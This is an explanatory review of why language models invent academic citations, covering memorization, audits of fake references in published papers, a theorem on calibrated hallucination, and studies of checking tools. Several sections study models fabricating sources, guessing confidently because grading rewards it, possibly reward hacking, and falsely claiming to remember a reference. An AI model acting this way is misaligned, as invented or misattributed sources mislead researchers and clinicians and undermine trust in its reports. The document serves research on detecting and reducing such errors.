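# Teaching language models to tell a remembered source from an invented one

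## How a model produces a citation without looking anything up

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and researchers use them to find literature, draft manuscripts and format bibliographies. When a user asks for a source, a model can write a complete reference, with authors, year, title, journal and page numbers, even without access to a library or search engine. Some of these references match real publications, while others match nothing ever published. Researchers call the unmatched ones "fabricated" or "hallucinated", meaning invented.

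When a language model gives a reference, a reader can check whether the work exists and supports the claim by searching for it and reading it. That doesn't settle how the model produced the reference. The model may have copied it from a document in its context, reproduced it from training text, or assembled it from fragments, and the result looks the same in all three cases. Researchers have begun to ask whether a model can learn to report truthfully which of these happened, and how anyone else could check the report.

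### Writing a reference from the weights

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts the text of a huge collection of documents well. The resulting base model continues any text with something likely to follow it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Anything the assistant can state without a document to read comes from what is stored in its weights, called parametric memory. This memory consists of tendencies for some fragments of text to follow others, and it contains no catalogue of publications.

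The fragments, or tokens, are words and pieces of words. To write a reference, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and everything it has written so far. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reference is therefore a product:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | request) = P(t₁ | request) × P(t₂ | request, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | request, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

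A language model generates a citation one token at a time, without consulting a record or checking whether the work exists. Small chances of error at each token compound over a whole reference. Suppose a reference is forty tokens long and the model draws each token in proportion to its probability. If the right token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the model reproduces the whole reference correctly about two times in three. At 0.8 per step, it does so about once in 7,500 attempts. The errors look plausible because the most likely alternative to the right surname is another surname from the same field. A wrong surname also affects the tokens that follow, making that person's usual journal a more probable continuation.

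*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) traces parts of one invented citation to real studies. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a marketing method that ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model cited a nonexistent paper, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", by Chitturi and three others, in a real marketing journal. Two of the surnames came from one real study, the opening of the title from a second and the journal from a third. The rest of the title and the numbers in the citation matched nothing.

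In the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) do the same for an invented review of single-session mental health treatments. The review's supposed first author does study such treatments, the co-authors have published with that author, and the volume number fits the year. The DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign, begins like the cited journal's real DOIs but leads nowhere.

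Different models blend what they have learned into different citations. Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, none of them searching the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year. All three titles were plausible for a machine-learning theorist, but every title and year was wrong.

### Why the famous paper comes out right

A famous paper's reference appears in thousands of bibliographies, lecture notes and blog posts, nearly always in the same words, so training gives the right continuation a probability close to 1. Niimi measured the effect on 100 references that GPT-4.1 produced for twenty computer-science topics. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 referred to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the references to real papers, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count.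 The midpoint of the fitted curve was near 90 citations, and near-perfect copies began at about 1,200. The paper that introduced the Vision Transformer, an image-recognition model, had more than 75,000 citations, and GPT-4.1 listed all twelve of its authors correctly. These thresholds come from a small sample from one model in one discipline, and Niimi estimated the upper one by eye, so they are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

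Some parts of a reference become reliable at lower citation counts than others. In Niimi's sample, titles and first authors became accurate first, while co-authors and journals needed about 1,000 citations. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to citation count (r = 0.04), which Niimi attributes to the model supplying a year typical of the topic instead of the year of the paper. Fame can also cause errors. Two heavily cited papers by Ian Goodfellow on generative adversarial networks have almost the same title, and several surveys use similar wording. GPT-4.1 merged them into a "review" that Goodfellow never wrote.

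In a larger test, reported in *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. Their error score is the number of wrong and missing names divided by the number of distinct names in the true and generated lists combined. For papers with at most two citations, the score exceeded 0.98 in every model. For the most cited papers, it fell to 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and to 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt offered no way to decline, so an assistant that is free to say "I don't know" would probably give fewer wrong names.

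Zhong and colleagues then made the task multiple choice, offering the true author list and three false ones. GPT-4o now scored 79% on the same barely cited papers, after correction for guessing. Its score dropped when the false lists included a real collaborator of the first author, but stayed far above chance. The weights evidently hold traces of many obscure papers that the model fails to recall when it writes freely.

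Model size matters as well. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the answers for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the scores followed an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of weights in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a topic with 100,000 works, the formula gives about 0.17 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.72 for one with 405 billion. Model size and the number of works together account for 60% of the variation in scores, and differences in training could explain much of the rest.

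The smallest models fill in citation templates. One with a billion weights gave nine references for political science, and eight were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Mid-sized models cite real papers but get details wrong, and the largest give mostly correct references.

### Origin and outcome

A model's citation can be retrieved, recalled or inferred. The model copies a retrieved citation from a document or search result in its context, the text available to it as it writes. It reproduces a recalled citation from specific text in its training data. It assembles an inferred citation from partial memory and general patterns, and the result may or may not match a real work.

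A citation produced without looking anything up can have one of three outcomes. The cited work may exist and support the claim; it may exist but be cited with wrong details or fail to support the claim; or it may not exist. The second group is hard to classify when counting hallucinated citations. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing education literature, describes a reference with a real title and the correct venue in which every author is wrong. The study classes it as hallucinated, but a check of titles alone would pass it.

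| Origin | Real, and supports the claim | Real, but wrongly described or not supporting | Non-existent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved** | A search result lists a drug trial, and the model copies its details and reports its finding correctly | The model copies the same details but credits the trial with a finding it did not make | A search engine lists a work nobody wrote, because published papers cite it, and the model copies the entry |
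| **Recalled** | The model reproduces the Vision Transformer reference in full, as a source on image recognition | The model reproduces the same faultless reference, as a source on speech recognition | An invented reference recurs in the training text, and the model reproduces it word for word |
| **Inferred** | The model combines a researcher's name, subject and usual journal, and such a paper happens to exist | The model attaches the wrong authors to a real title and venue | The model assembles the RFM paper that Niimi took apart |

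A single reference can fit more than one row. For example, GPT-4.1 might reproduce a title from training and guess the year. For references already in print, there is usually no record of what the model had in its context, so an outsider can only infer the row from the kind of error.

In two cells of the table, whether a citation exists doesn't match how the model produced it. One is the inferred citation that turns out to be real. On a medical topic with many publications, a guessed title ending in "a systematic review" has a fair chance of matching a real paper. An existence check will correctly pass the reference. But if the assistant adds that it remembers the paper, that provenance claim, meaning the model's own statement of a citation's origin, is false. For scores in the middle of their curve, Smith and colleagues could not distinguish a corrupted memory of a real source from a chance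 resemblance to an unrelated one. A developer who labels every existing reference "recalled" and trains a model on those labels will teach it to describe lucky guesses as memories.

In the opposite case, a model accurately remembers a fake source. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing number of Google Scholar entries that lead to no real publication but already appear in the reference lists of other papers. In biomedicine, some invented references have reached systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). Developers often train models on the same open-access papers, so a later model could reproduce a fake reference exactly as it appeared in the training text and truthfully report that it recalled it, even though the work doesn't exist.

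Zhao and colleagues predict this loop but did not observe a model completing it. If Niimi's thresholds are roughly right, a fake reference that appears in only a handful of papers is too rare for a model to recall exactly, so for now it is more likely to reach a reader through a search result than through a model's memory.

### Judging where a memory came from

People face a version of the same problem. Psychologists call judging where a memory came from source monitoring, and *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) gave it its standard framework. People have to infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much sensory detail it has and whether a time and place come with it, so an imagined event with enough vivid detail can pass for a remembered one. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, gives everyday cases, such as deciding whether one took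 a pill or only thought about taking it, or telling a joke to the person one heard it from. Johnson and colleagues also discuss cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one.

Part of the comparison with human memory is sound. People often recognize a name they could not have recalled unaided, and GPT-4o's multiple-choice results show the same pattern.

A model may lack the cues that help people tell a remembered source from an invented one. Someone who has read a paper may remember something about the occasion. Pretraining spreads each document's effect over weights that millions of other documents also adjust, so a trace of the encounter may not remain for the model to consult. Vividness is a poor guide too, because the model produces recalled and invented references by the same procedure and with equal fluency. A model can also learn the phrase "I remember reading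 this" from human writing, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to it.

### How many invented references reach print

Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The team searched for each title in two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references and repaired garbled titles, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. A Google Scholar search resolved some of the remainder. In that search, the team accepted any title that several papers had cited, so a nonexistent paper with enough citations would have counted as real.

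Odd formatting and poorly indexed venues produced unmatched references before chatbots existed, and the share of such references held steady through late 2022. Zhao and colleagues used that share as a baseline and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, or about 12,700 references a month. They extended the trend to the end of the year to reach their headline estimate of 146,932 non-existent citations in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the monthly figure comes from PubMed Central, where the team examined only a tenth of the papers.

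The method does not identify which individual references are invented, and something other than AI could in principle have raised the unmatched share. Still, the link to AI is fairly strong. Across arXiv's subfields, the excess rises with the estimated use of language models in writing (r = 0.44), and it is larger in papers with more signs of AI-assisted prose. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants which search the web and compile references may have contributed. If so, a model retrieved some of these citations and then garbled them.

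Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues confirmed fabricated references one by one for a research letter that *The Lancet* published in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), software looked up each reference's identifier, compared the record with the details in the citing paper, and filtered the mismatches. A reference counted as fabricated only if searches of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar all failed to find it. Among 97.1 million references, the team found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, 2,564 of which had just one or two. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

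The two audits differ widely on how common fabricated references are. Topaz's rate for the end of 2025, 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, is roughly 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao's figure for PubMed Central a few months earlier is about twenty times higher. Much of the gap probably comes from fabricated references that the Lancet team missed. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* notes that the team excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one. The team also estimated that 91% of its flagged references were truly fake but, as Practical Neurology points out, did not estimate how many fakes it missed. Its count of 4,046 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the total.

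## Why models invent sources

Researchers offer two main explanations for invented references. The first is that the model's weights don't hold the reference, so the model fills the gap with plausible text. The second is that developers reward guessing when they tune models toward scores and preferences that favor answering confidently over admitting ignorance.

If missing knowledge were the only cause, the rate of invention would depend only on how hard a reference is to recall. It would be high for obscure and very recent papers and would fall as models grow. If models also invent sources because guessing is rewarded, the rate should also change when a model's knowledge stays much the same, for instance when a developer turns a base model into an assistant or a user asks for sources instead of a plain answer.

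### The Kalai–Vempala theorem

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that pretraining can lead a model to state falsehoods even if every training document is true. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work out such a fact if it has never seen it, though it could in principle learn to add two numbers it has never seen together.

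Suppose the training data consists of ten posts, each stating one fact of this kind. One fact appears in three posts, another in two, and five facts appear in one post each. Half of the posts therefore state a fact that appears in no other post, so it is reasonable to expect about half of future posts to state facts missing from the collection. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

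The theorem applies to calibrated models, meaning that the facts a model generates with a given probability make up, on average, the same share of real writing. This differs from the usual sense of calibration, in which stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a calibrated model were trained on the ten posts, at least about half its output would have to be facts it has never seen. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more lunches could have happened than did, so nearly all of that output would be false.

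Ten posts are too few for a guarantee. For larger collections, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with at least 99% probability:

false share ≥ one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ plausible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and the one-off share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. With a million documents, a one-off share of 20%, a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007. At least 19% of the model's statements of this kind are therefore false.

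The proof assumes that each document contains at most one fact and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and it leaves out prompts. Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to questions and "I don't know" answers. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the statements it rates as likely, scaling those probabilities up or down would lower its training error, and training generally makes such improvements.

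Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran simulations in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. The rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts that appeared only once. They then gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, which made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its false statements. This is consistent with the theorem, because a model can avoid errors by giving up calibration. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors but predicts text very poorly.

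### Why the theorem rarely applies to references

The theorem applies poorly to references, as Kalai and Vempala point out. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on a university web page and in several indexes. Except for papers published in the last few days, most references should therefore appear more than once in the training data, and the theorem doesn't explain why a model would invent them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another possible cause. A model may have more weights than there are articles in the world, but it also has to store everything else in them.

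Limited capacity fits the evidence on famous papers better than the theorem does. In Niimi's sample, GPT-4.1 was reliable only for heavily cited papers, but a fact leaves the theorem's one-off group once it appears twice. Other evidence points to missing knowledge in this broader sense. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which GPT-4o generated 274,000 references for 10,000 papers without searching. Between 40% and 50% of the references existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited 10% of papers in their field.

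Models also have trouble citing recent papers, because few other documents mention them yet. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for either "seminal and foundational" or "recent and influential" references. The models invented 55.0% of the seminal references and 74.1% of the recent ones, and every model did worse on recent work. Both rates are well above the audit's overall average of 42%, so they probably come from a harder subset of the prompts. The difference between the two rates is therefore more informative than their level.

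In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked models for references from a limited range of publication years, typically the latest five. With this restriction, the share of references that they could match to a database record fell from 38% to 12% for Claude Sonnet and from 24% to 2% for GPT-4o. Yet almost every reference had a year inside the range, and the models still produced about five references per request, even when they could recall few real papers that qualified. Missing knowledge explains why so many of those references were wrong, but not why the models supplied them instead of stopping at one or two.

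### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while declining to answer scores zero, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

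A model that knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 questions and declines the other 400 scores 600. A model that knows the same 600 but guesses at the rest, getting one in ten right, scores 640 and states 360 falsehoods. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the guessing model higher.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but its grading scale could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained invented information. They repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), and they propose scoring rules that penalize wrong guesses.

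The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show how much this incentive affects real models. In a summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the tests don't directly cause hallucinations. The incentive can change models' behavior only if developers train or select them for high scores. Most of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, coding or factual knowledge, and a model can do well on them without citing anything.

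A person or program comparing two answers may prefer the one with sources without looking the sources up. Training on such judgments would reward a model for citing works whether or not they exist. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on a stand-in measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track.

### Changing the prompt while the weights stay fixed

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this possibility with 900 questions, registering the hypotheses and analysis before querying any model. There are 300 questions each on US federal court cases, academic papers and medical research. In each field, 100 are about well-known works, 100 are about real but obscure works with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 are unanswerable because the work doesn't exist. Naboulsi searched four databases for each made-up title and rejected any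 that resembled a real one.

A model should be about equally unable to recall an obscure work and a nonexistent one. If models invented sources only because they lacked knowledge, they should behave similarly in both cases.

Naboulsi put the questions to twelve checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. They came from three families whose weights anyone can download: Tülu 3 with 8 billion weights, Tülu 3 with 70 billion, and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. Each family supplied four checkpoints:

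- the base model;
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers;
- the model after preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better;
- the final release.

Each checkpoint answered every question under four conditions, giving 43,200 responses in total. The neutral prompt contained only the question. The other prompts also asked for at least two academic citations, told the model to admit uncertainty instead of guessing, or asked for at least three detailed paragraphs without mentioning sources. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases and with a language model that could search the web, and counted a response as fabricated if it contained at least one invented citation.

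| Type of work | Question alone | Citations requested | Uncertainty invited | Longer answer requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Well known** | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% | 13.8% |
| **Obscure but real** | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% | 30.3% |
| **Nonexistent** | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% | 68.1% |

*Share of responses with an invented citation, all twelve checkpoints combined (Naboulsi).*

In the table, invention under the neutral prompt rises steadily from well-known works to nonexistent ones, which shows that knowledge matters. The wording of the request also matters. Inviting uncertainty cut the rate for nonexistent works from 55.0% to 13.9% without any change to the weights, while asking for citations nearly tripled the rate for well-known works. Part of that increase probably comes from asking for two citations, because a model that recalls the one famous paper still has to find another source, and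 one invented source is enough to count against the response.

Base and post-trained models differed greatly, which the combined figures don't show. After adjusting for differences among questions and checkpoints, Naboulsi estimates that asking for citations raised fabrication from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models and lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in base models. The pattern held in all three fields. The size of the rise in post-trained models is less certain than its direction, because the original checking procedure accepted many database matches that turned out to be wrong. Without the later correction, the rise was from 31.7% to 57.2%.

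A request for citations may also lead a model to write more, which gives it more room to invent references. A request for a longer answer, used to control for this, produced an estimated fabrication rate of 45.5% in post-trained models, about 11 points above the neutral prompt and 28 points below the request for citations. The uncorrected procedure put the gap between the longer-answer and citation requests at 13 points. Length therefore accounts for some of the effect, but the citation request clearly adds to it. For nonexistent works, however, the combined figures show more fabrication with the request for a longer answer than with the request for citations.

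A response with more citations also has more chances to include an invented one. Across all checkpoints, asking for citations raised the average from 0.87 to 1.48 per response, while the share of responses with any citation hardly changed. If each citation had an independent 40% chance of being invented, a response with two citations would have a 64% chance of counting as fabricated, compared with 40% for a response with one. When Naboulsi adjusted for citation count in a later analysis of fifteen checkpoints, the odds ratio comparing the request's effect on base and post-trained models fell from 6.75 to 2.28. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference, so some of the effect remains.

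The three extra checkpoints in that analysis were the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. With them included, asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models from 35.2% to 74.9%, almost exactly as before. In base models, fabrication fell only from 11.9% to 10.1%. The earlier drop nearly disappeared because of the Qwen base model, where fabrication rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, much as in a post-trained model. Naboulsi doesn't know why. Qwen's pretraining data might have contained many examples of assistants answering questions, but the study can't test that.

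The other three base models have low fabrication rates because they seldom cite anything, not because they are cautious. They mostly ignore instructions to provide citations, and a response without citations counts as free of fabrication even if it is useless to the person who asked.

### What changes during post-training

Following each family through training shows when the citations appear.

| Model family | Measure | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Final release |
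|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tülu 3 8B** | Any citation | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| | Invented citation | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
| **Tülu 3 70B** | Any citation | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| | Invented citation | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| **OLMo 2 13B** | Any citation | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| | Invented citation | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |

*Share of responses containing each, all four prompts combined (Naboulsi).*

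Most of the rise in invented citations appears at supervised fine-tuning. This weakens the reward-hacking explanation, because at that stage the model imitates example answers and has no reward to exploit. Reward could still have an indirect effect if a preference-trained model wrote those examples. Preference optimization then adds another 12 to 16 percentage points, so reward may also have some direct effect. The last stage adds almost nothing.

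Dividing the second measure by the first gives the approximate share of citing responses that contain an invention. For OLMo 2, that share is a little over 60% at every stage. For the larger Tülu model, it is just under half at the start and at the end. It rises substantially only in the smaller Tülu model, from about 44% to 66%. In two of the three families, post-training therefore seems to have increased fabrication mainly by making the model cite more often. The comparison is rough, since base and post-trained models may cite on different questions.

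Training raised fabrication about as steeply for well-known works as for obscure but real ones. On questions about the obscure works, estimated fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases. Naboulsi had predicted the fastest rise for these works, where models should be most prone to invent sources, but the odds ratio for the extra rise per training stage was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21).

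With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. With fifteen, the chance was 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction, to 0.93. The result counts against the idea that these models learned to invent sources selectively, when a real one is hard to find. It is weaker evidence against Kalai and colleagues' argument, in which guessing is rewarded on any question the model can't answer.

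Naboulsi also built a simple preference model to test whether a careless judge would favor the behavior. It scored responses by the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked, without checking whether the works existed. When it compared responses from the OLMo base model and its final release, it scored the final release higher 86% of the time. When both responses had the same number of citations, that fell to 52%, close to chance. This kind of judge rewards quantity, and convincing details make almost no difference. Because Naboulsi built the model for the study, the result shows what a careless reward could encourage but is only weak evidence about the rewards that the developers of Tülu and OLMo actually used.

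Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but not proven. The main rival explanation is ordinary instruction-following. A model that complies with a request for sources it can't check will invent some as a side effect. The longer-answer control rules out length as the full explanation, but it can't distinguish instruction-following from reward hacking. That would require training otherwise identical models with different rewards, for instance rewarding one for every citation and another only for real ones.

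The instruction-following explanation currently has better support because it fits both the early rise during supervised fine-tuning and the strong effect of a single line inviting uncertainty. Neither explanation requires a model to recognize that its citation is false. Naboulsi trained a probe on one model's internal activations that could often tell invented citations from real ones, but that signal may not influence what the model writes.

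### Citation requests in commercial systems

All of Naboulsi's checkpoints have downloadable weights, and none is a leading commercial assistant. Naser's audit suggests that whether commercial models cite sources also depends heavily on the request. When its prompts asked questions without requesting references, the ten audited models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses. Naboulsi's models often cited sources under the neutral prompt, but many of those questions were about a particular work.

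*GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of invalid citations ranged from 14% to 95% across 13 models, but that changing the prompting style or the number of references requested at once had no consistent effect. The study attributes the errors to limits in the models' bibliographic knowledge. This result is compatible with Naser and Naboulsi's finding, because every prompt in the *GhostCite* experiment requested references, while Naser and Naboulsi also tested prompts that didn't.

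The effect of asking for more references may depend on how many the model can recall. Zhao, Tang and Qian asked models for either five references or a literature survey containing eight. With the survey, the share of references the researchers could confirm rose from 38% to 48% for Claude Sonnet, but fell from 9% to 2% for the much smaller Qwen 2.5-14B. A survey gives a model more freedom to choose well-known papers, which helps only if it has learned enough of them.

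*Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examines 36 academic-style documents from Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims instead of inventing references. The sample is small, but it suggests that if we simply stop asking for sources, readers may see fewer false references but still get false claims, with no citations to check them against.

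## Checking whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

Looking up every reference in a paper by hand is slow, so developers have built programs to do it. An existence check tests whether the cited work is real and its details are right, and a support check tests whether the work backs the claim. Both take several steps, and an error at one step usually affects the next.

### From a line of text to a database record

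The program first extracts the references from the document. In a PDF, a reference can run across a column or page break, and the program may drop half a title or join two entries. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reads images of the pages. Naboulsi used a language model to extract 40,840 citations from the answers in the fabrication study. Such models handle untidy formatting well, but they may correct a faulty reference while copying it, and the program then checks something the writer never cited.

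Next, the program splits each reference into fields, such as title, authors, year, venue and identifier. The developer has to decide what happens when a field is missing. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that relied heavily on title and author similarity and passed six fakes, all with titles very close to a real paper's. For two of them, the tool had failed to extract any authors, and because it reused the title score for a missing field, a convincing title was enough to pass. Treating a missing field as a mismatch would avoid this error but would flag real but incomplete references.

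The program then searches indexes for a matching record. Naboulsi's procedure covers Crossref (where publishers register DOIs), the general indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, PubMed for medicine, and CourtListener for US court opinions. Semantic Scholar was unavailable during the study because the access key didn't work. A gap like this can make a real citation look invented, but not the reverse. Some tools search much less, such as HalluCiteChecker, one of five tools compared in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026). It uses local copies of three databases that mainly cover computer science and physics, so it would miss most medical papers.

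### Deciding what counts as a match

Authors often change a title between preprint and journal, and indexes sometimes drop a subtitle, so most tools accept titles that are similar but not identical. A looser threshold rejects fewer real papers but accepts more fakes, such as those Shi and colleagues made by replacing a technical term in a real title. Their checker, also called CiteAudit, skips the web search if a reference is similar enough to one it has already verified (above 0.92, where 1 is identical). This saves time, but a reference with one altered word or a wrong year might well pass.

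After finding a similar title, the program compares the other fields. Under Naboulsi's rule, a real work cited with the wrong year or venue has a metadata error and counts as real. A real title with another real work's authors counts as fabricated, because no such work exists.

CiteAudit has a stricter rule:

score = title × authors × identifier × venue × year

Each term is 1 if the field matches the record and 0 if it doesn't, so one wrong field makes the whole reference "fake". The rule does allow for variant spellings of names and differences between a preprint and its published version.

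A case from Naddaf and Quill shows how much the choice of rule matters. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac came across a reference whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint. The reference is fake under CiteAudit's rule. Under Naboulsi's, the wrong journal is just a metadata error if the title is close enough to identify the preprint.

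### Why "not found" doesn't mean "invented"

Naboulsi's index search classified each citation as real (21.7%), fabricated (42.9%) or unverifiable (35.4%). Academic indexes don't cover US case law, so failing to find a court opinion there is not evidence that it was fabricated. Naboulsi searched for cases in CourtListener instead and labeled those without a match unverifiable. Without this rule, many real but little-known opinions would have counted as fabricated.

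Even so, the index verdicts agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample of 50 citations. Naboulsi assigned those labels without seeing the program's verdicts. Since 88% of the sampled citations were real, a program that called them all real would have scored almost twice as well.

Failed searches are common even for carefully edited papers. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) describes a check of 1,212 references in 24 peer-reviewed papers from the publisher PLOS. The procedure verified an average of 91.7% of the references, leaving roughly 100 unverified, but only three to five were fabricated.

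Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, ran 100 references from the AI search tools Consensus and Undermind through a checking service. It flagged seven as particularly suspicious, and all seven were real. Some had no DOI, some had a different title in another version, and others had garbled names or titles. One export had shortened "Cite Unseen" to "Unseen". When developers use a checker to reward models in training, false alarms like these would penalize a model for citing real but poorly indexed work.

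### A judge model that searches the web

Naboulsi sent the 31,980 citations whose index verdict was "fabricated" or "unverifiable" to a language-model judge that could search the web and open pages. If the judge classified a citation as real or fabricated, that verdict replaced the index verdict. Otherwise, the index verdict stood.

With the judge, agreement with the human labels rose from 46% to 96%. Calling every citation real would have gotten only four fewer right, and the sample had six fabrications, so the difference could have been chance. Naboulsi then labeled 150 more citations, chosen to include many more fabrications. After weighting, the procedure was right 71.9% of the time, compared with 54.6% for calling every citation real. It caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated were.

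When the judge changed a verdict to real, it was right 43 times out of 45. Verdicts of fabricated were right 48 times out of 60. Accuracy was lowest for citations that the index search had accepted as real and the judge had never examined, with only 12 of 20 verdicts right. Naboulsi therefore sent another 6,852 of these citations to the judge. This correction accounts for the higher of the two fabrication estimates given earlier for post-trained models.

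A judge that uses search is also limited by which pages it can open. In the re-check, it could not verify 2.7% of citations, and it mentioned a blocked page in its written reasoning for nearly a quarter of those. The share was highest for medical citations, whose sources are often behind publishers' access barriers.

The judge's behavior also changed during the study. For the first 16,500 citations, 1.6% of its verdicts had no recorded attempt at verification. For the next 7,500, that share rose to 12.9%, and the share of citations judged fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%, though the mix of citations had barely changed. For questions about well-known works, the share of citations judged real fell by 11 points, which suggests that the judge was failing to confirm real works.

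The recorded effort then recovered, but the share of citations judged fabricated stayed at 49.8%, so poorer web access can't be the whole explanation. Naboulsi has no other explanation. When the judge re-examined 500 earlier citations after the recovery, using identical prompts, about one verdict in six changed.

This drift makes the study's absolute fabrication rates less reliable than its comparisons. Naboulsi detected no difference in drift between training stages or between prompts. A separate test based on recorded effort showed a difference, almost entirely under the prompt that invited uncertainty. Anyone who uses such a judge for months should regularly rerun it on references with known answers.

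### Checking support against the text

A real work may still not say what a writer claims it says. Naboulsi planned to count these citations separately, as "misgrounded", but the judge gave no citation that label. It is unlikely that every real work supported its claim, so the judge probably stopped in most cases once it had confirmed that the work existed. With court cases in particular, it tended to confirm only the case's name.

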